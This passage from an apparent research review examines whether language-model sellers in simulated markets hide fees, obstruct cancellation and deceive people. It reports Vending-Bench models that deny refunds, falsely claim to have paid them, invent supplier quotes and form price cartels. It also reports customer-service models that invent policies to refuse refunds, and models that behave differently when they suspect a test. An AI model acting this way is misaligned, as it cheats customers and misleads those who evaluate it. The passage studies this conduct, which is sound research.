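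0.64 × $12 + 0.28 × $15 = $11.88

in fees, which more than covers the $10 loss on the daily rate.

This resembles Gabaix and Laibson's model, but the refuelling charge is a wasteful way to raise money. It brings in an average of $4.20 per rental, while the 72% of renters who avoid it each give up an hour worth about $8, which averages $5.76 across all renters. A seller could drop the charge, add $4.20 to its daily rate and leave the average renter better off. Huang and Xiao likewise calculate that a seller with no fees would beat the standard contract, so competition should eliminate the fees even if nobody has an assistant.

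### What the sellers control

Each period, every seller's language model receives the seller's accounts and a recommendation from a pricing tool. The tool calculates the most profitable rate and fees from the share of the seller's own customers who have paid each charge. The model can ignore the advice on fees but must keep its daily rate within 10% of the tool's figure. It also chooses where each charge appears and whether to obstruct cancellation. A seller that lists both charges and doesn't obstruct cancellation can display a verified transparency badge, which renters valued at about $6.50.

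The fees start out buried in the agreement, so these labelled choices test whether sellers keep or extend that practice, not whether they would come up with it themselves.

Huang and Xiao run each market for eight periods without assistants, then make six copies of it. One copy continues without assistants. In another, half of the renters receive an assistant that can only give advice, and in a third the assistant can also cancel the bundle. The other three copies repeat these conditions with sellers that can no longer change anything. All six share the same renters, errands and random draws, so differences between them should come from the assistants or from the sellers' reactions.

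Across 30 markets, assistants that could cancel reduced unchanging sellers' fee income by $4.34 per rental. Sellers that could react recovered about 55% of this loss by raising the daily rate, not by hiding the fees better. They charged no fees in 19% of seller-periods (each is one seller in one period), compared with almost no seller-periods when nobody had an assistant.

Sellers had the more aggressive option of accepting cancellations only by phone. When a seller did this, assistants cancelled on time in at most 13% of rentals, compared with 97% normally.

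### Renters who read and renters who do not

Few sellers used that option. On average, 5.6 of the six sellers held the transparency badge, and only about one in 18 obstructed cancellation in any way. Huang and Xiao attribute this openness to the renters, who read the terms on 82.5% of days, rather than to the assistants. Sellers with the badge had to list their fees but could still charge them. Renters in a comparison group without assistants still paid an average of $12.70 a day in fees.

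Real buyers read far less. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They found that only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Huang and Xiao also tested language-model sellers with simple programmed renters that do not read the terms. These sellers obstructed cancellation on half their storefronts, and the comparison group paid $14.60 a day in fees.

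This contrast is the most direct evidence that language-model sellers obscure their terms more when buyers are less likely to notice. If the sellers had the same instructions in both cases, they must have reacted to their accounts, which record how well each approach pays. That would be closer to learning from reward than to repeating a habit. However, the two groups of renters differed in more than how they read the terms. One group consisted of language models planning a day of errands and the other of simple programs, and something else about the programs could have made obscuring the terms more attractive.

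Simulated buyers can also make hidden fees look too profitable. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares customers played by language models with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy. It may therefore underestimate how many of these customers a seller would lose by adding a charge late in the sale.

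### A different model, or a pricing tool in charge

In another test, Huang and Xiao changed only the sellers' language model. The original model, Gemma-4-31B, followed the pricing tool's advice on fees about a quarter of the time. The replacement, from a different model family, usually followed it. With the replacement, sellers charged no fees in 87% of seller-periods, all sellers held the badge, and none obstructed cancellation.

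If the tool's calculations were right, Gemma's fees were costing it money, and by keeping them it may have been the worse of the two models at seeking profit.

Huang and Xiao conclude that a seller's conduct on fees depends on its model and not on the renters it faces. The swap supports the claim about models, but it cannot show that renters don't matter, because the renters were the same before and after. Huang and Xiao's markets with non-reading renters suggest that buyers matter too, at least for obstruction. The way a company sets up its agent may also matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that the prices such agents reach depend on deployment choices and competitors as well as on the model and the prompt.

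In six of the original markets, Huang and Xiao then let the pricing tool set the fees instead of the language models, and told the models that its fees would apply. The models could still choose where to print the charges, whether to obstruct cancellation and, within limits, the daily rate. With assistants in the market, the share of seller-periods without fees rose from 19% to 89%. The models proposed the tool's fees 99% of the time.

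The tool stopped recommending charges because too many customers had learned to avoid them, not because the charges were dishonest. In a separate market made up entirely of simple programs, sellers followed the tool, and renters cancelled and refuelled as often as the language models had in the initial tests. Before assistants arrived, the comparison group there paid $12.70 a day in fees, the same as in the main market. Letting a pricing tool set fees therefore does not protect buyers if they keep paying them.

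Not everyone gained from the fee-free market. Renters with assistants spent $94.70 a day instead of $90.90, probably because sellers raised the daily rate to replace the fees they had collected from other renters. Renters in markets without assistants spent less, $99.80 instead of $101.30.

Huang and Xiao offer these results as hypotheses about real markets. Their renters failed a screening test because they read too much, and the researchers went ahead under a fallback rule. Both the test and the rule had been set in advance. The comparisons between sellers cover only a few model families, and prices in the main markets were still changing at the end. The sellers also knew that the tool would set the fees, so the transfer shows how they respond to an announced rule, and may not show what would happen if a company switched to the tool without announcing it.

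### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new gearbox, but the customer often has to trust the mechanic. Economists call services like this credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both the buyers and the sellers in such a market.

Each market has four sellers and four buyers. A buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and gains $10 if the seller solves it. Only the seller knows which problem the buyer has. A thorough treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs $2 and solves only the small one. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and buyers choose a seller or stay out and keep $1.60.

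A seller can cheat in three ways. It can give the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem (undertreatment), give the thorough treatment to a buyer with a small one (overtreatment), or bill the cheap treatment at the thorough price (overcharging). With no rules against cheating, it earns the most per customer by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price, p. The buyer then gains an average of

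0.5 × $10 − p,

and should stay out if p is more than $3.40.

In one-round markets, sellers told to maximise their own payoff set average prices of $5 and $7. They always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Sellers with no stated objective intended the same, and buyers stayed away from both kinds of seller.

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and buyers came back. When sellers were maximising their own payoff, the higher price settled at around $4 to $6, which was still too much for a buyer who expected to be cheated. The table shows how often buyers with a big problem received the cheap treatment. The figures for people come from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules.

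| Sellers | Anonymous | Identifiable | Anonymous, but buyers can check the treatment | Identifiable, and buyers can check the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 2% |

People cheated less when buyers could recognise them or check what they had done. GPT-5.1's behaviour barely changed unless its prompt told it to consider the buyer. AI sellers maximising their own payoff overcharged in 99% of cases when anonymous and 95% when identifiable, compared with 79% and 62% for people.

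The simulated buyers did little to discourage this, because they looked mainly at prices and gave little weight to the sellers' incentives. When payoff-maximising sellers were identifiable, the four buyers in a market earned about $55 between them over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out.

A liability rule, which forces sellers to solve the buyer's problem, ends undertreatment but not overcharging. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) finds that in earlier simulations with such a rule, even sellers told to maximise the combined payoff of both sides always overcharged. Overcharging moves money from the buyer to the seller, so it doesn't change the combined payoff.

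These sellers exploited buyers' ignorance, which the market's rules had created by hiding the buyer's problem from the start. The experiment therefore tested willingness to profit from obscurity more than willingness to create it. Erlei and Meub worded the choices neutrally and called the two sides Player A and Player B, but GPT-5.1 may well have recognised a standard economics experiment.

Even the sellers with no objective were instructed to stay in character and find a strategy for the game. Unless the liability rule applied, their prompt also stated that they were not legally obligated to solve the buyer's problem, which a model could reasonably read as a hint about how to behave.

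Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* that language models also misreport quality in a market for ordinary goods. Their GPT-4o sellers chose each product's real and advertised quality separately. The sellers exploited the weaknesses of a market that relied only on customer ratings, and deceived less when they could lose a deposit for a false claim.

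### Do "self-interested" sellers pursue profit?

A model told to seek profit may not be good at it, or may respond to the wording in some other way. Zhu and Chang (2026) tested this in *When Guardrails Look Effective* with simulated hotel bookings, in which Qwen2.5-14B played the seller under three prompts.

| Seller's prompt | Average profit | Questions per dialogue aimed at extracting more from the buyer |
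|---|---|---|
| Be compliant | 25.8 | 0.17 |
| Be self-interested | 57.5 | 0.17 |
| Stronger pressure for profit | 33.8 | 0.83 |

The seller under the strongest pressure asked more questions of the kind a greedy seller might ask, but it earned much less than the merely self-interested one. The test used only 18 dialogues with three types of buyer, on a small and now old model, so the difference in earnings could be due to chance. Zhu and Chang call the result inconclusive and do not claim that the model ignores profit.

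They found other problems in their own market. They tested two rules, one against asking buyers about their budgets and one against forcing optional extras into the basic package. When offers had the same form and buyers chose between them in the same way with and without the rules, the rules changed the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 7.2, −13.9 and 23.8 with small, medium and large models. The rules had seemed to raise these gains by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 in an earlier comparison, where sellers under the rules also used a different form for their offers and buyers chose between those offers differently.

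Zhu and Chang also reran the conversations with the four buyers for whom the rules had appeared to help the large model most, by an average of 229. After three more runs of each case, the average fell to 37.6, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

These problems weaken the findings whether the seller hides the fee or shows it. A model told to pursue profit may hide a fee for other reasons, such as playing the part of a ruthless seller or picking the choice its options seem to suggest. If it shows the fee, it may be honest, or it may have worked out that disclosure is more profitable. It may also just be bad at making money, in which case a more capable model with the same prompt might hide the fee.

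Erlei and Meub's sellers illustrate the first problem. In the one-round markets where buyers could check the treatment, sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged an average of $5 for the cheap treatment and $9 for the thorough one. They made $3 on each, so cheating earned them nothing extra, but they still planned to cheat. Their prompts clearly affected them, since an instruction to care about fairness nearly ended undertreatment, but their payoffs alone do not explain what they did.

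The second problem applies to the replacement sellers in Huang and Xiao's market. They may have dropped their fees because they deferred to the pricing tool, and if so, they might also have followed a tool that recommended hiding the fees. The comparison between reading and non-reading renters is more convincing, because it varied how profitable obstruction was likely to be and the sellers' behaviour changed in the expected direction.

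Larger experiments do show that profit instructions change models' behavior, though on tasks unrelated to fees. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) ran 3,600 trials in which eight models received ambiguous reports about workplace and product safety. Without a stated objective, the models recommended alerting the company's board 74.4% of the time. The rate fell to 60.5% when the prompt made profitability their primary objective, even though the prompt also warned them not to miss serious risks.

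The models differed widely. The instruction made OpenAI's o4-mini about 21 percentage points more likely to dismiss the concern, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no change. The effect was not specific to profit. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to maximise efficiency increased dismissals by 9.7 points and one to maximise profit by 8.3, while an instruction to prioritise safety had almost no effect. Prompt wording also affects prices in pricing experiments. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' comparison of two profit-seeking prompts and again found that one led to higher prices.

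*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) isolates the effect of an incentive on a model doing customer service. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to confirm that it knows, for instance, that a customer is entitled to a refund. They then give it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie, and compare its answers with those it gives without that reason. A model that passes the first check and then denies the refund cannot have done so out of ignorance. If it denies refunds more often under the incentive, the incentive is the likely cause.

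## Do language-model sellers mislead customers when told only to make money?

Huang and Xiao's sellers chose where to print a fee from a short list of places. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a whole business and writes its own messages. The published results do not cover hidden fees, but customers ask for refunds when items are faulty. A seller that never pays these refunds keeps money it owes. If it also tells customers that it has paid, it obscures the terms of the sale, because customers who believe it will stop asking.

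### A year of running a vending machine

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-seller version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. Usually four models each run a vending machine at the same location and compete for customers. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes out of business if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. The models have tools for checking their bank account and stock, keeping notes and sending emails. They can also see their competitors' prices and stock, and send one another money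 or products. Each model's score depends only on its own profit.

The prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Li and colleagues searched 52 archived Arena prompts and found no instructions for or against deception or collusion. The goal is therefore close to just making money, although a model could read "whatever it takes" as permission to break rules.

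### Refunds, supplier quotes and cartels

Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with $8,017.59, above Gemini 3 Pro's previous record of $5,478.16. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. The model also deceived suppliers about its purchase history and tried to coordinate prices with competitors.

Andon Labs later compared Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented quotes from other companies to get better prices from suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited only real ones.

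If 300 customers each asked for $2.50 back, refunding them all would cost $750, a noticeable share of a few-thousand-dollar balance. GPT-5.5 still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Andon Labs covered two later Claude models in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and the Japanese site TechFeed describe Andon Labs' July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5.

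| Model | Customers | Suppliers | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Falsely told a customer it had processed a refund | Lied about its purchase history and invented quotes | Tried to coordinate prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Paid no refunds | Invented quotes | Joined price cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid all refunds | Gave real quotes | Joined cartels in some runs, refused every invitation in others |
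| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | No deception found | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Considered skipping a payment | Invented a competing quote | Started cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, but made no false promises | Invented quotes | Joined price agreements and broke 11 truces |

Opus 5 refunded about $1.42 per simulated year. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely claim to have paid customers, which was an improvement in that one respect. Customers with valid complaints still received almost nothing, so a test for false statements alone would have missed most of the harm.

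Misleading people was neither necessary nor sufficient for making money. Fable 5 lied to a supplier but finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. Opus 5 had the highest average balance in its group, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, which talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that advantage may have come from invented quotes. But Opus 4.8 also sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 and often left its machine mostly empty.

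The simulation may also understate how much bad service hurts a seller's profits. Andon Labs notes that the simulated customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If they do not avoid a seller that ignored their complaints, a model has little to lose by ignoring complaints.

Most of the evidence for lying consists of examples that Andon Labs picked from very long records. These examples show that a model lied at least once, but not how often.

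Andon Labs has better figures for price fixing. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. Cartels harm customers by raising prices, and Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after one agreement, but customers could see the new prices. GPT-5.6 Sol was dishonest towards its competitors when it proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, and customers paid less. A single "misconduct" score would therefore be a poor measure of how a seller treats its customers.

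### False claims in 2,583 emails

Li and colleagues systematically counted misconduct in 20 Arena runs with 13 models, but only in emails between competing sellers. A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to fix prices or divide the market.

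By this measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. Every run had at least one, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and 21% involved collusion. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as judges, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%. All three judges may have missed cases. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand, and the main judge's initial sorting found only about four of the seven misaligned ones.

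Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The main judge found no stated intent to deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails that had a reasoning summary. Most of the false claims concerned past events, such as whether the sender had made a payment or delivered goods. But the sender could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its bank records, and in 73% of these cases it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. The judge also found 69 other emails that had seemed harmless but whose reasoning showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something. The summaries leave out much of a model's reasoning, so these counts are not enough to determine how many falsehoods were deliberate.

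A model that wrongly tells one customer it has paid a refund might have lost track of its accounts, but that explanation is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which paid none of hundreds of refund requests.

Li and colleagues also looked for conditions that predicted misaligned emails:

- **Recent treatment by the other seller:** the odds were 1.65 times as high if one of the last five emails from that seller had been misaligned. This would raise a 10% chance to about 15%.
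- **Low stock:** the odds were 1.58 times as high, but the link was weaker when other models did the judging.
- **Time:** the odds fell by about 10% every 30 days. Over a full year, that is a drop of about three-quarters.
- **Falling revenue:** there was no clear link, although few emails had enough data for this test.
- **Ability:** models that earned more when running a business alone were no more likely to send misaligned emails, or to target weaker models.

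Misconduct declined over time, whereas one would expect it to rise if the sellers were learning that dishonesty is profitable. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have tested one another early on and then settled into a routine. The study did not vary these conditions experimentally, so it cannot show that any of them caused the misconduct.

### What an ordinary profit goal changes

Vending-Bench does not test the same model running the business without a profit goal. The experiment by So, in which a profit goal made models less likely to recommend alerting the board, did compare the same models with and without such a goal, but it used reports about safety. Each model read three reports from a fictional manufacturer 50 times under each of three prompts. One prompt gave no objective, and the other two put profitability first.

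In one of the ambiguous reports, workplace safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator pointed out that they were still below the reporting threshold. A profit goal raised the share of responses that accepted such reassurances by 6.8 percentage points. When the prompt also described the downsides of both overreacting and missing a real danger, the increase was 5.4 points.

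The models acknowledged the risks in more than 99% of their written reasoning under all three prompts. But with the main profit prompt, the share in which they used financial arguments to dismiss a risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, while the share in which they used them to support raising the alarm fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. Whatever its goal, every model raised the alarm when the danger was unmistakable, such as an immediate fire-safety violation.

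A model might treat a mandatory fee disclosed only in the small print as one of the ambiguous cases. If so, a profit goal could make it more likely to accept the practice. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because its models wrote internal assessments and did not deal with customers. In the follow-up with other objectives, even asking for "sound business judgment" increased dismissals by 7.2 points.

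### Denying a refund the model knows is due

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* directly tests whether a model lies to customers, after checking that it knows what the customer is owed. It covers 18 models and eight kinds of customer service, including retail refunds, billing disputes and subscription cancellation. In 64 of the 112 cases the customer is entitled to the outcome they want, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse.

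Another language model plays the customer, who can look up the company's policy. GPT-5.1 then checks the conversation for false claims. The table shows how often six of the models made false claims to customers who were in the right, averaged over customers with high, medium and low trust in the company.

| Model | No business pressure | Business reason to refuse | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
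| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 13% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5% | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 53% | 86% |

The 18 models averaged about 24% to 25% when there was a business reason to refuse. The difference from the first column is strong evidence that many models will mislead customers when it benefits a company. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 almost never did, which fits how they treated customers in Vending-Bench.

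The models usually lied by inventing a rule. In one conversation, Llama-3.1-8B falsely told a customer who was closing an account that company policy allowed a refund as store credit instead of to the customer's card. Among lies about subscriptions, including those that models told when instructed to lie, 95% involved a false policy and 90% put pressure on the customer. These tactics would make it harder for a real customer to cancel, even if the written terms were clear.

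Some of the false claims were less serious than a denied refund. In about a third of the uninstructed conversations that contained a lie, the model also mentioned the customer's real entitlement at some point. Excluding those conversations lowers the average deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with complete records.

The models lied about as often to suspicious customers as to trusting ones, even though, among the 11 models that lied most, only 18% of lies succeeded with the most suspicious customers, compared with 58% with the most trusting. By contrast, Huang and Xiao's sellers obstructed cancellation more when renters did not read the terms. The difference may arise because those sellers saw accounts showing what each approach had earned, while the customer-service models had less opportunity to learn from results.

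Rewarding a model for the company's preferred outcome did not make it produce false claims noticeably more often. Llama-3.1-8B made false claims in 51% of test conversations before further training and in 52% after training on successful refusals. Training instead on conversations in which the customer received what they were owed lowered the rate to 40%. These training runs were small, so they do not show that longer training on profit would be harmless.

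### What sellers say they would do, and what they do

Lei and colleagues asked their GPT-4o sellers about their intentions while the market was running. Each market had ten sellers and ten buyers and lasted ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality product cost $2 and sold for $3, or for $8 if the seller falsely advertised it as high quality. Cheating earned $6 per product, compared with $4 for honestly selling a high-quality one. With a budget of $18 a round, a seller could earn $54 by cheating on nine products or $16 by making four good ones. Buyers had enough money to buy every product and did so, so bad ratings did not reduce a seller's sales.

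The researchers questioned the sellers in separate interviews that the sellers did not remember afterwards. Every seller answered that it would switch to low quality if the market were about to close and its reputation no longer mattered. On average, 63% answered that they would reset their identity to escape bad reviews, and 43% that they would exploit the opening period, when buyers had no ratings to go by.

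The sellers' behavior was less extreme. In markets that relied on ratings alone, they advertised low-quality goods as high quality in about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%), although cheating was always the most profitable choice. When sellers could back their claims with a deposit, this fell to 14 of 462 sales (3%).

The interviews probably exaggerate the sellers' intent to mislead. Sellers were offered two ready-made answers, one of them often openly dishonest, and some questions did not fit their situation. The question about resetting an identity described every seller as having many bad reviews because of its "past fraudulent behavior", whether or not that was true. Another question was about cutting prices, which the sellers could not do.

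The sellers' main prompt also said that they could advertise any quality regardless of what they made, and it included a calculation of the profit from doing so. The sellers were therefore choosing between explicit options, with a strong hint towards misleading customers.

Messages about financial trouble did not increase cheating. Lei and colleagues posted warnings about debt, higher platform fees or a price war, and found an average of 7 to 10 false sales per run in markets without deposits. This was fewer than the 46 in the original market, but sellers in these runs could also talk to one another, which may have changed their behaviour.

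### Is "whatever it takes" an instruction to cheat?

A person given the Vending-Bench prompt might reasonably conclude that the owner does not care how they make money. If so, a model that leaves a refund unpaid is closer to following instructions than to acting on its own idea. The same objection applies to the customer-service study, whose refund prompt tells the model to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation". That goes well beyond a profit goal, because it tells the model which outcome to prevent.

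However, strong wording does not always make a model cheat, because it leaves the choice of methods to the model. GPT-5.5 paid every refund even under the "whatever it takes" instruction. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 told no lies when the prompt gave them a business reason to refuse.

The phrase "whatever it takes" may still matter a great deal for the models that do cheat, since Fish and colleagues found that small differences between two profit-seeking prompts changed prices considerably. There seems to be no published test in which Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 runs the same business without the phrase in its prompt. Li and colleagues' search of the Arena prompts does not answer the objection, because they looked for words about deception and collusion and would have missed this phrase.

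The safety experiment avoids this problem. Its main prompt asked models to pursue profit but warned them against missing serious risks, and several still became more likely to dismiss those risks. An ordinary profit goal can therefore affect a model's judgement even when the prompt doesn't suggest that the rules don't apply. But the increase was modest, and no comparable experiment has measured how such a goal affects refunds or fees.

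### Do the models behave this way because nobody is real?

Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that thinks this way might treat real customers better. Lei and colleagues' sellers did not have to infer that the market was a simulation, because their prompt described it as one.

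Awareness of a test can also make a model look better than it is. When Opus 4.8 decided against one price-fixing scheme, it called the idea "risky and probably against the rules". Another time, it considered whether other sellers could report it, then agreed to fix prices anyway. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." If Opus 4.8 was honest mainly to avoid a penalty in the test, it might be less honest in a business where it expected nobody to check.

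Fable 5 treated some acts as off limits even in the simulation. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. In one run it called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect more than acts that do serious harm. If so, hidden fees and ignored complaints would be worrying, because each instance is small and hard to notice.

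Different tests can also give opposite impressions of the same model. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, five days before Andon Labs published its results on the model's invented quotes and ignored refund requests. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models can tell a test from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

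A little evidence comes from real customers. In an earlier experiment, a Claude model running a physical vending machine promised refunds that it never processed, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. But the model also told customers that it would meet them in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, so it may have been confused rather than dishonest. Andon Labs has since let AI agents run a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, according to a summary of Petersson's talk from AI Engineer (2026). The refund records of such businesses would be a better test, because the customers are real and can complain to someone other than the model.

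## Is it discovery or imitation?

A language model that withholds a refund or puts a fee in an appendix may have learned that doing so is profitable. It may also be repeating human practice from its training text. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* calls the second possibility "inheritance of harm." One way to look for imitation is to examine what models produce when they have no sales to learn from.

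### Web pages for a shop with no customers

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2025), 20 people used ChatGPT to build a web page for a fictitious shoe shop. Ten made a product catalogue, and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the page so that more customers would prefer the shop's own shoe or subscribe to the newsletter. The requests had to be neutral, so they could state a business goal but not mention design elements such as buttons and colours, tell ChatGPT to enlarge or highlight anything, or use words such as "force".

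Fourteen of the 20 first drafts contained no deceptive design. By the third version, every page had at least one, and the average page had five. ChatGPT added invented customer reviews, limited-time messages, low-stock warnings and, on four pages, a disguised newsletter sign-up. Only one participant received any warning, a mild one about pre-ticked boxes. When Krauß and colleagues reran five participants' requests on other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced at least two deceptive designs each time, while Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two.

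ChatGPT cannot have learned these designs from sales during the study, because there were none. It also did more than copy whole pages. It explained its changes with terms such as urgency, scarcity and social proof, so it seems to have applied general advice about persuasion to the goal it was given.

The study had no comparison group with two revisions but no business goal, so some of the increase may come from the pages getting longer. It also defined deception broadly, including placing the shop's own shoe first and offering a discount that nobody could check because the shop did not exist.

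### The audit of 1,296 shop components

A larger audit used fixed prompts instead of participants. In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) found deceptive designs in more than a third of 312 shop page components. They expanded the work to 1,296 components and retitled it *Deception at Scale*.

In the main part of the expanded audit, four models each made 15 kinds of component, such as a shopping cart, a sale banner and a membership cancellation form. Each model made each kind six times under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,080 components. One prompt stressed business interests, such as larger orders and returning visitors, another stressed the user's interests, and the baseline stressed neither. The audit's other 216 components tested prompts meant to reduce deception.

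Four annotators with a background in interaction design looked for the five categories of dark pattern described earlier. They disagreed often at first, so they wrote more detailed rules. The final analysis included a pattern only if at least two annotators found it in the same component. Their agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

They found at least one deceptive design in 603 of the 1,080 components, or 55.8%.

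| Components made with | Share with at least one deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Prompt stressing user interests | 46.7% |
| Baseline prompt | 52.5% |
| Prompt stressing business interests | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7% |

The increase with the business prompt was statistically significant, but the decrease with the user prompt was not. DeepSeek-V3 did significantly better than Grok and Gemini. The type of component mattered more than the prompt or the model. All 72 sale banners contained a deceptive design, compared with 5.6% of search panels.

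More than half of the baseline components were deceptive even though their prompts didn't mention profit, which points to imitation. But every prompt also told the model to make the component closely resemble one from a real online shop, so the audit measures what models imitate when told to.

The models used a different mix of tricks from human-made shops. In an earlier study of about 11,000 shopping sites, social engineering, such as low-stock messages, made up 91% of the deceptive designs. In the audit it made up 14%, while interface interference, such as a brightly coloured button, made up 63%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a single component leaves less room than a whole page for claims about other customers.

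Their method may also have affected the mix. The annotators relied partly on the models' own explanations of when a component would appear and how users could interact with it, and such explanations can be wrong. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) checked 120 interfaces from five design tools and found that the tools had not carried out about a quarter of the design choices they described, and 34% of those for interactive features. Some of the deception in the audit may therefore exist only in a model's description.

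Most of the deceptive designs the annotators found, such as a red button meant to create urgency, did not obscure prices or terms. Sneaking, the category that covers fees disclosed late, accounted for only 37 of roughly 1,060 instances, and in 24 product listings it consisted of showing high ratings without the number of reviewers. The business prompt produced 210 more deceptive designs than the baseline, but 206 of these were interface interference or social engineering. The audit is good evidence that language models already have manipulative selling habits, but much weaker evidence that those habits include hiding fees.

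### Telling the two apart

A practice that appears before any reward cannot be due to the reward, but an increase after training is harder to interpret. Suppose that in El and Zou's experiment, 0.91% of Qwen's 2,048 training pitches, or about 19, contained a false claim, the same share as in the later test. Even if all 19 had won, the share among the winning half would only have doubled, to about 1.8%. If training made Qwen reproduce the mix of winning pitches exactly, pitches with false claims would have had to win 79% of their comparisons to raise the share to the observed 1.43%. That seems high, because customers liked Qwen's new pitches no better than its old ones. For Llama, the required win rate is 53%, which is more plausible.

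Researchers can get a clearer answer by making hidden fees lose money partway through an experiment and checking whether the model drops them.

Testing models in a market with no human precedent would also help, especially if copying human sellers there would reduce profit. Suppose the simulated buyers overlook whichever charge comes first on the page and notice all the others. Human sellers usually put unwelcome fees near the end, so a model that imitates them would do the same and lose sales, while a model that learns from profit should move the fee to the top. The researchers would have to leave the buyers' weakness out of the prompt, because a capable model that knew about it could work out where to put the fee without copying human sellers or learning from sales.

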